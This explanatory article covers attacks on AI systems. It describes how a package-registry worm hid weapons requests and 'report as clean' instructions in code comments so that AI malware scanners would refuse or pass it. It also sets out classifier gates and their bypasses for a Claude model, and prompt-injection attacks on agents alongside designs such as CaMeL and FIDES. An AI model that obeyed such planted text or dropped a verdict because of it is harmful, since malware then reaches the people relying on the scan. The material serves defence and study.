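Programmers build much of their software from packages, bundles of code that they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Since September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud has been spreading through these registries. It steals access tokens from programmers' computers and uses them to publish infected versions of the packages those programmers maintain. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) links the early waves to a group called TeamPCP. The group released the worm's source code on May 12, 2026, so anyone could have launched the later waves.

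New variants began to appear on June 1. According to SecurityWeek's *Over 100 NPM, PyPI Packages Hit in New Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attacks*, a variant called Miasma first infected 32 of Red Hat's npm packages. Hades, a PyPI version of the same worm, followed about a week later. *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, a report by the malware-scanning company Socket, puts the total at 471 malicious releases (411 on npm and 60 on PyPI) of 143 packages. SC Media gave a total of 473 releases.

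Both totals cover the whole campaign, including releases without the weapons text. Zscaler lists no attempt to mislead AI scanners in the Red Hat attack. One of the Hades packages, langchain-core-mcp, contained only a loader that searched the victim's computer for the payload, the file that does the stealing.

The attackers put the weapons text at the top of the payload file, in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the code. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, they told the AI that it was running in an unrestricted mode without safety guidelines, then asked it to create biological and nuclear weapons. The scrambled malware came after the comment.

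StepSecurity (2026), another security company, reports instead that the planted text instructed the model to ignore the scrambled code and report the package as clean. The two companies examined some of the same releases, including one of ensmallen, a machine learning library. The text may have varied between the two versions of the payload file that Zscaler lists, or one long comment may have contained both messages.

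### From refusal to pass

Many development teams now use language models to read suspicious packages, because a model can often work out what scrambled code does when fixed rules can't. The scanner sends the model an instruction to judge whether the file is dangerous, followed by the file.

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, an article for the security company JFrog, Cohen (2026) explains how the weapons text interferes with AI scanners. A separate safety layer checks the model's input and output. If either appears to concern a forbidden subject, the layer cuts off the response and returns a refusal. The scanner then has no verdict, and a carelessly designed pipeline treats the missing verdict as "nothing found".

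The file therefore goes through two gates. The model classifies the code as malicious or not, while the safety layer, a topic gate, controls whether anyone sees the result. The attacker only has to trigger the safety layer. If it wrongly blocks the analysis because of the weapons text, the scanner fails to report the malware.

The attacker also has more freedom than a spammer, because a comment can contain anything without changing how the malware runs. As Cohen points out, the comment's position makes no difference when a safety layer evaluates the whole file at once. However, a scanner that reads the file in order may stop before it reaches any code.

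Earlier attacks also turned a gate's false positives against its users. Nelson and colleagues made a spam filter block legitimate mail, and *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers could make a model's safeguards block legitimate requests. In both cases the blocking itself was the harm, whereas a scanner's refusal to read the Hades file does harm only if somebody then installs the package.

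There is a practical reason for a pipeline to pass files it has not read. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested AI scanners on 512 large npm files. In five of the six set-ups, about 30% of the files were too big to analyse. The researchers counted every unread file as harmless when they calculated error rates, because checking so many by hand would be impractical across the whole registry.

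### Asking for a clean verdict

An earlier npm package used a more obvious approach. It posed as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool and stole passwords and keys. The security company Koi reported in November 2025 that, in one line of the code, the attacker asked the reader to forget everything it knew and claimed that the code was legitimate. No other part of the program used that line. The package was downloaded nearly 17,000 times. Koi does not know whether the line ever fooled a scanner, but Koi's own scanner, which looks for such attempts, detected the package because of it.

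This approach works only if the model believes the text or obeys it. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a large test of how often that happens. In March 2026, the company found a script on its network with thousands of lines written to assure AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Its researchers then added similar comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and asked seven models to judge the scripts.

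With 20 added comments per script, one cheap model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, and another's from 72% to 67%. Of the other five models, four caught more scripts and one caught the same share. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models did better than with none.

Cloudflare instead emphasises how detection varied with the proportion of comments in a file. Without added comments, the models caught 67% of the scripts on average. They caught 53% when comments made up less than 1% of a file, and 98% or more when comments made up over a quarter of it. Cloudflare concludes that adding a few comments can make a model miss a malicious script, but adding many makes detection more likely.

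File size probably explains much of this difference. Comments tend to make up a tiny share of huge files, and where they make up a large share, the original script is usually small. With no comments added, the models caught at least 94% of scripts under 500 KB but only 18% of those over 3 MB.

At 1,000 comments, two of the strongest models also sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict, although nobody had asked them to refuse. A pipeline that blocks a script only when the model returns the word "malicious" would let those scripts through.

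The weapons text can work without persuading the model. Training a model to ignore instructions in the files it reads should make it harder to persuade to report malware as clean, but that training does not help if a separate safety layer cuts off the answer.

### JFrog's test of one file

Cohen and colleagues at JFrog gave several models one Shai-Hulud file from npm that contained planted text made to look like classified documents about weapon systems. They used ordinary chatbots, APIs, Claude Code, and a model running on their own computer.

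Claude's safeguard fired in every mode. Gemini's fired over the API but not in its chatbot, which identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen processed the whole file and flagged both the planted text and the scrambled code.

In the blocked cases, the testers saw the model start to identify the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text too, before the safety layer replaced its analysis with a refusal. Together with Gemini's split result, this is good evidence that the models were capable of the task and that the safeguards caused the failures.

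But the team tested only one file. Cohen does not report how often they repeated each run, or what happened when they removed the weapons text. Without that comparison, we cannot rule out that the malware itself contributed to the refusals, since *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models also refuse legitimate defensive work that contains security terms. The team used general-purpose products, not a commercial package scanner. The test shows that such refusals happen, but not that any registry or company accepted a package because of one.

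There is little other evidence. Tom's Hardware mentions a user whose chat was paused when they asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to scan the Hades file, a test the article calls "by no means scientific". Socket's AI scanner flagged langchain-core-mcp, but that package lacked the payload file containing the weapons text. Cohen expected the results to change as vendors adjusted their safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have replied publicly, and nobody seems to have published a larger test.

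The security company ESET later found the trick in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloaded more malware, and a comment in it asked for help with building a nuclear weapon. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, the group usually targets the transport and energy sectors. ESET infers that the group considered that the target's defences might include an AI system, but does not report whether the comment stopped one.

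### A refusal is not a pass

Zscaler, Cohen and ESET all recommend that a scanner treat a missing verdict as unresolved. Cohen would send the file to a program that checks it against fixed rules, to a sandbox (an isolated computer where the code can run safely), or to a person. Zscaler and ESET sell security products, and Cohen works for a company that does, but the advice is sound whoever provides the second check.

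Suppose a scanner reads a million packages, of which 1,000 are malicious, and 50 of those contain weapons text that causes a refusal. Suppose the safety layer also refuses one harmless package in 10,000, or about 100 in total. If the pipeline counts refusals as passes, those 50 malicious packages get through. If it holds refused packages for review, there are about 150 to check, and a third of them are malicious, compared with one in a thousand overall.

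These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. But holding back refused files should create far less work than holding back oversized ones, because legitimate packages are often large and rarely contain requests for help with a nuclear weapon. An attacker could try to swamp the reviewers by uploading many harmless packages with weapons text, so it would make sense to give refused files to a second model before a person looks at them. In JFrog's test, three of the five models read the file without trouble.

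A scanner can also try to prevent the refusal. Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads a file. This would have removed the Hades text, but not the line that Koi found, which was part of the code. The program that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues built removes comments and shortens long names and long quoted text, since an attacker can write anything there, but a brief request for a weapon might still remain.

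With that program, the scanners could analyse at least 98.8% of the large files, and the share of malicious files they missed fell by up to 18.6 percentage points. The gain came mainly from making files small enough to read, and the researchers did not test weapons text.

Cohen and Zscaler also advise clearly separating the file from the scanner's instructions, so that the model treats the file only as material to examine. This should help against embedded instructions to return a clean verdict, but it may not help if a safety layer reacts to the topic of the whole input, because the input still contains the weapons text.

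### Checks that do not need a model

Socket wrote that the planted text was "not a magical bypass against static detection". *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes this passage. Static detection examines code without running it, for example by searching for patterns from known malware, measuring how random a piece of text looks, or parsing the code to see what it would execute. None of these methods depends on a file's topic, so a request for a weapon can't stop them.

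Cohen lists three signs in the JFrog sample that such methods could find. The package was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run, but it started a program when installed. It executed a scrambled string, and it required Bun, a program for running JavaScript, for no good reason.

The attackers' use of Bun also exposed some of the Hades packages. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that they uploaded six Python packages with Bun, although programmers normally use Python tools for this. Endor Labs quarantined all six within 30 minutes. The Hacker News describes a related attack in which a Python formatting checker stopped the worm twice because the attacker's file didn't follow the project's formatting rules.

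Static checks can also miss malware. Some Hades packages started the malware from a compiled file, where a review of the Python source would not find it. langchain-core-mcp left out the payload, so it could escape rules that expected to find loader and payload together. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues observe that fixed rules have limited success against attackers who adapt, which is one reason companies added language models. The weapons text is a reason to keep both kinds of check, and not to let a failure of one cancel a warning from the other.

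The planted text can also count as evidence against the package, since a machine learning library has no reason to include a request for a nuclear weapon. Such text is easier to detect than lexical camouflage, which looks ordinary, because it has to be conspicuous to trigger a safeguard. A scanner that removes comments should therefore search them for this text first.

Weapons text in a package does not prove that the package is malicious. Software for testing AI safeguards may well contain requests for weapons, and Cloudflare warns against flagging legitimate AI applications just because they include instructions to a model. But a request for a weapon in a graph library is a good reason to hold the release until someone examines the code.

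## Claude Fable 5: routing by topic at scale

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of approved organisations the same underlying model with different safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the model is good enough at hacking and biology to help people do serious harm. Fable therefore has a topic gate that sends requests about those subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus. This means the weaker model gets some of the hardest questions, which a cost router would send to the best model.

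### From request to fallback

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four areas that can trigger the gate in Fable 5 and its September successor, Fable 5.1: offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware; much of biology, including virology and drug design; distillation, which means collecting a model's output to train a rival; and a few specialised tasks in developing frontier language models. Classifiers check for these subjects in every request and in everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a web page can trigger the gate even if the user's question was innocent.

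Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cybersecurity check in Fable 5.1. A probe screens all traffic by examining the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing a text, and passes on anything that appears to concern cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block. As with OpenAI's small first-stage classifiers, a text that the probe misses never reaches the second stage. But the probe may be harder to mislead with vocabulary than a classifier that has only the text. To answer a disguised request, Fable has to work out what the user wants, and some trace of that may appear in the activations.

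When the gate fires, the system reruns the request on Opus 5 if it concerns biology or chemistry, or on the older Opus 4.8 if it concerns offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the gate again. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too.

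Developers who call Fable from their own software get no fallback unless they set one up. Without one, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success, along with a reason for stopping. A program that checks only the status code would treat the block as a finished answer. A similar error can cause a malware scanner to pass a file it never analysed.

Fable 5.2, released on November 9, works the same way but blocks less. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in those two categories, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. The gate still stops penetration testing (authorised attacks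 that test a system's defences), exploit writing and most biology research. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, but the reported figures measure how often the gate blocks requests, not how many harmful ones it misses.

### Training from a constitution

Anthropic modelled Fable's classifiers on the method introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Developers write a constitution, a set of rules describing which content is harmful and which is allowed. They use it to generate many example prompts and answers, vary those examples, and add a large pool of harmless text to reduce false positives. The classifier learns from the examples, so Anthropic, unlike the operator of a judge, has to retrain it whenever the rules change.

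The 2025 system, which testers attacked for thousands of hours, used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. This helps against camouflage because a disguised question is only useful to an attacker if the answer contains what they wanted. But the answer can be disguised too. If a bank customer has explained that jam jars stand for shares, advice on which jars to fill looks harmless by itself.

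*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Running this on all traffic would take a lot of computing power, so lightweight classifiers screen everything and escalate only suspicious exchanges. With added probes like the one in Fable 5.1, the system needed a fortieth of the computing power of the baseline exchange classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

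That criterion favours the defence, since an attack that unlocked seven of the eight questions would still count as a failure. Even so, having few refusals and no complete break is impressive. Fable's gate fires much more often, in just under 5% of sessions at launch, according to Anthropic's early data. A session can contain many requests, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but Fable's gate also covers far more subjects.

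For the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about, and kept adding attacks generated by automated attackers. This is a form of adversarial training, which did little to protect BERT when the attacker could run a new search against the retrained classifier. Anthropic's robustness test allows such a search. An automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the protected model, learns when the gate has blocked it, and can go back to try something else. An attack counts as a success only if a separate check confirms that it achieved its harmful goal. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

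### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. In the earlier bank example, the jam-jar question got through because it scored 0.6, below the threshold of 0.7. A threshold of 0.4 would have stopped it, along with every harmless request that scored between 0.4 and 0.7. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model.

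A margin can also limit what a successful disguise achieves. If new wording moves the boundary only slightly, the attacker gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic believes this happened in June, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos three days after their release, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's tests then showed that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration.

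This is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Other bypasses may give them more, and Anthropic expects people to find some that do. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

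In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that many users thought Fable had become less intelligent when it returned in July. An outside benchmarking group found that the model was unchanged and that the gate was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Because the two models have identical weights, the gap is a fairly direct measure of how much the safeguards lowered Fable's score on that test.

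Anthropic set the widest margin in biology. Earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. One reason was a test in which the model, without any training for the task, beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The same skill could help people design gene therapies or dangerous viruses.

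Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) announced a narrower gate. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People can now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and school biology, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic estimated that waiting for the better classifier would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months.

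### Why most flagged requests can be harmless

Let *p* be the share of sessions in which somebody is trying to do harm, *t* the share of those that the gate catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions on which it fires by mistake. The probability that a flagged session is harmful is then

*P*(harmful | flagged) = *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

In an invented example, 100 of a million sessions are harmful. The gate catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 4% of the others. It flags 95 harmful sessions and 39,996 harmless ones, so 99.8% of the flagged sessions are harmless. Catching all 100 harmful sessions would barely change that percentage, because it would add only five flagged sessions.

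Cutting the false positive rate helps more, but even after a large cut, most flagged sessions would be harmless. If the rate fell by 85%, to 0.6%, the gate would flag about 6,000 harmless sessions, which would make up 98.4% of all flagged sessions. At a rate of 0.05%, harmless sessions would still make up 84%. Anthropic has not published the real share of harmful sessions, which may be far from the one in 10,000 assumed here.

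Anthropic checked that the new classifier in the August revision still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content, meaning work that could serve good or bad ends. If it catches all of this content that the old one caught, then at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic considers fine.

In the invented example, the gate interrupts about 420 harmless sessions for each harmful one it stops. That ratio would be absurd for a spam filter, but it could be justified if the harmful session might contribute to a biological weapon and the other 420 users still get an answer from Opus. It is harder to justify for a debugging request, where the harm is smaller and the user may have chosen Fable because Opus couldn't solve the problem.

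### Dangerous work that looks like ordinary research

Anthropic says it blocks so much biology because sophisticated actors can make "dangerous tasks look like ordinary research pursuits". It cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies note that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The assessment is evidence that such actors exist, but not that any of them has disguised a request to an AI model, and Anthropic describes no such case.

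The statement is still plausible, because an attacker may need very little disguise. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A drug developer and a poisoner could send an identical question about that venom.

Unlike in lexical camouflage, the text here stays the same and the effect depends on who receives the answer. If two users send the same text, a gate that reads only the text has to stop both or neither, however much it is trained on wording.

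Fable's gate sends both ordinary and dangerous virology to Opus 5, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising one as the other. The task would have to look like a patient's question or a student's homework. That disguise is probably much harder to keep up, because a request for detailed technical help needs technical terms, which have few synonyms. The August revision must have made it somewhat easier by admitting more questions about health and education, but it left the research subjects blocked.

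Anthropic has tried to divide dual-use cybersecurity work by risk, so that defenders can scan their own code. IT Brief New Zealand describes four groups of activity (prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign), each with its own safeguard response. For ordinary users, Fable 5.1 blocks the prohibited and high-risk groups. It will look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are less likely than defenders to have the source. This rule depends on the material a user supplies, so a false story about the user's purpose shouldn't affect it. But it offers little protection to open-source software, whose code anyone can download.

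One outside test supports Anthropic's statement better than the threat assessment does, at least for cybersecurity. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for known vulnerabilities. It never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and it found no universal jailbreak, a method that would work across many harmful tasks. It reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split a task into defensive or educational requests, each of which Anthropic's policy allows.

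A gate that checks one request at a time can't detect when several permitted answers combine into something harmful. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests. It can detect these attacks only if it can link the requests.

According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker fallback model. Anthropic argues that this gives attackers nothing new, because Fable 5.1 performs almost the same on cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.8, which was already available. The fallback therefore reduces what an attacker can do from Fable's level to Opus 4.8's, but does not eliminate it.

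### The cost to defenders

Security researchers complained within days of the launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said Fable rejected anything even "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post (*Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The post itself may have triggered the gate, since the classifiers check what the model reads. Another researcher, quoted in cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), had the same trouble with code review.

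Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security start-up, told TechCrunch that Fable treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and downgraded the user. He guessed, in remarks relayed by AIChief, that the filter was largely "keyword based". That was probably wrong, since Anthropic's account of the later Fable 5.1 describes a semantic gate that uses a probe and a language model. But the guess was reasonable, because a semantic gate with a low enough threshold fires on nearly everything close to a topic, which looks much like a keyword list to a user.

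Suiche also called the caution understandable at such an early stage and expected it to ease. Fable 5.1 did block significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5.

In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that defenders lose time whenever a model refuses to unscramble malware or explain an exploit, while attackers use models that don't refuse. The main example is from July, when an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model it could run itself. Bianco points out that few organisations could have made that switch in the middle of an incident.

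Bianco does not name the cloud model, so the example isn't evidence about Fable in particular. Fable would normally have passed the request to Opus 4.8, which might or might not have helped. How far freely downloadable models lag behind matters more. If they can already do what Fable's gate withholds, the gate mostly burdens defenders. Bianco thinks these models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Anthropic's case depends on Mythos still being much better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than anything an attacker can download, and that advantage may not last.

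Even if Anthropic is right, defenders without special access get Opus 4.8 on flagged tasks, so the best model's lead over the attackers' tools doesn't help them, as Bianco points out. Bianco advises them to measure how often their models refuse and to have another model ready.

### Charging for tests and checking customers

Attackers can learn that their wording failed from the same notice that honest users see when a fallback occurs. Anthropic first tried to avoid this in one area. The Context (2026) reports that the company's documentation described some safeguards against AI research tasks as deliberately invisible to the user. Anthropic later apologised in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It explained that hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false positives, while visible ones are easier to work around and so need to block more.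 Anthropic made them visible anyway, because users should know which safeguards apply to them.

Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests, so attackers pay for some of the feedback they get from the gate. If the gate blocks a request about biology, distillation or frontier model development before Fable has begun to answer, the user still pays for it. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and it chose these categories because they have the lowest false positive rates. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage.

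The charge is small for short tests. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a 1,000-token request costs one cent. Sending 69,000 of them, about the number of test messages used in the most thorough attack on a spam filter, would cost $690. A state weapons programme could easily afford that, though long agentic tasks cost much more per attempt. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the gate pays for the blocked request and then for the answer from Opus, minus a credit for some of the repeated processing.

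Verified access deals more directly with the problem that two people can send the same words. Through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic checks who the customer is and then relaxes the safeguards for that field. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in either field to apply for Mythos through these programs. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says Anthropic is also starting to consider "account trust signals" for its Opus models, but doesn't specify what they are.

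Vetting lowers the formula's *p*, the share of harmful sessions, so an even larger share of flagged requests from vetted virologists would be harmless. Each false positive would also interrupt somebody's work, so a looser gate makes sense for them. But a vetted employee could turn malicious, or somebody could steal an account, and the looser gate would then be less likely to stop the misuse. Anthropic therefore still has reason to monitor what verified customers do.

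OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which cnBeta describes as opening more of its models' abilities to legitimate security work. The Context sees both programmes as following the same template, in which customers must prove their identity before using the strongest capabilities. It objects that this makes using the best tools a question of admission. That seems a fair worry for students and independent researchers, who may have no employer to vouch for them, although a gate based only on wording would have to block them along with everyone else.

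Any Claude Enterprise customer can also use Mythos 5.2 without being admitted to the cybersecurity programme. They get access through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, monitors it for changes and tracks whether anyone has fixed the problems. Because these customers use the stronger model for a fixed set of defensive jobs, much less depends on how they word a request.

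## Permission by origin and action instead of wording

In the first bank example, the permission gate checked the recipient's address instead of the message's wording. Several research groups have built whole agents on this principle. Their gates allow or block an action based on where each piece of data came from (its provenance) and what the action would do with it.

Later researchers often compare their designs with CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

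### Planning before reading

CaMeL uses two language models. The first sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not what the tools return. It turns the request into a short program, in a restricted version of Python, that specifies which tools to call and in what order. The second model handles emails, web pages and files. It can extract a name or write a summary, but it can't call tools, and the first model never sees its output. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Outside text may influence which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

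Simon Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in his design. The second model still reads hostile text, so an attacker can trick it into returning the wrong email address, and the planned program will then send the document there.

To deal with this, CaMeL runs the program in an interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy written in advance.

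Suppose a bank employee asks the assistant to find the address in Bob's latest email and send him the fee report. The first model might write a program with four steps:

1. Fetch Bob's latest email and store it as *email*.
2. Have the second model extract an address from *email* and store it as *address*.
3. Fetch the fee report and store it as *report*.
4. Send *report* to *address*.

The policy always allows the assistant to fetch emails and reports, but it allows sending only to a trusted recipient. The email came from outside the bank and *address* came from the email, so *address* is untrusted. The interpreter stops at step 4 and asks the employee for approval unless *address* matches one the bank already trusts.

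Suppose an attacker has taken over Bob's mailbox. The attacker could write an email ordering any AI that reads it to send the report to the attacker. Or the attacker could imitate the EchoLeak email, never mentioning AI and telling the employee that Bob has a new address. Either version may fool the second model, but *address* still comes from the email, so it gets the same label and the interpreter stops at the same step. In the earlier notation, *g*(*x′*) = *g*(*x*) for every rewording *x′*, because this gate's label depends on the source of the text. The attacker could get past the check by supplying an address that the bank already trusts, but then the report would go to somebody the bank trusts. The email also can't make the assistant search the customer database, because the program has no such step.

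The wording may still influence the employee, who has to decide whether to approve the address and might believe the story about Bob's move. The interpreter would also stop an honest email about a real move.

### Tasks lost and tokens spent

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, and combines them with hidden instructions to make 629 attack cases. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to its original paper as cited in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026).

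That loss is small, but later tests found a much larger one. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on three models with its policies enforced.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
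| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) used an adapted version of CaMeL's code and found that no attack succeeded in 629 cases, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

Approvals probably explain much of the gap between these figures and the original 77%. Hempel and colleagues ran every defence without human intervention, so a task that needed one click from the user counted as a failure. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that on the banking tasks, CaMeL completed 32 or 34 of 48 runs with its policies off, depending on the model, and 18 with them on, a drop of about 30 percentage points. In ordinary use, some of those failures would become questions for the user.

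In 97 of the same work's 144 banking attack cases, the attacker needs a tool call that would normally never appear in a program written for the user's task. The plan alone should stop these attacks, without any labels, but two of them succeeded when the policies were off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the first model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, which let the file's author choose the tool.

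Some tasks are hard to plan before reading anything, so Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of a test on open-ended tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner's programs have to account for what might appear on the screen, so they averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo. The adapted agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

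CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

CaMeL reduces task completion less with stronger models. On a benchmark of multi-step professional work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without policies, so these figures measure only the difficulty of planning in advance.

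Better models also resist more attacks without added defenses. In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, hidden instructions succeeded in 36% of cases against an undefended GPT-4.1 and in none of 949 cases against GPT-5.5. The test used standard attacks, so it is weak evidence that better models need CaMeL less. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that, in a large trial, attackers who adapted to their target had some success against every frontier model tested.

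### FIDES and the tasks it saves

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a related system from Microsoft called FIDES. It gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then for anything derived from both *x* and *y*,

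*R*(*x*, *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one report and Bob, Cy and Di may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either report is.

FIDES can enforce two rules with these labels. An action with serious consequences goes ahead only if trusted data led to it, and data is sent only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers. If the first rule fails or an operator has relaxed it, an attacker could get the agent to send an email, but the second rule would still prevent the agent from emailing a confidential report to an outsider.

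Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the planning model receives only a variable name in its place. If the next step depends on the text's content, a second model without tools can read it and reply in a fixed format. For example, the format might allow only a yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting. Rewording the email could still make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction.

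Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. Adding the same checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but FIDES usually completes more tasks under those checks, as the table shows.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
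|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES did worse on travel because GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks.

The perfect security score depends on every field being labeled correctly. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real operator has to guess which fields an attacker might use. One wrongly trusted field could let an attack through.

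### Six patterns for restricting an agent

CaMeL and FIDES are general systems, but many agents do only one job and can be simpler. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm.

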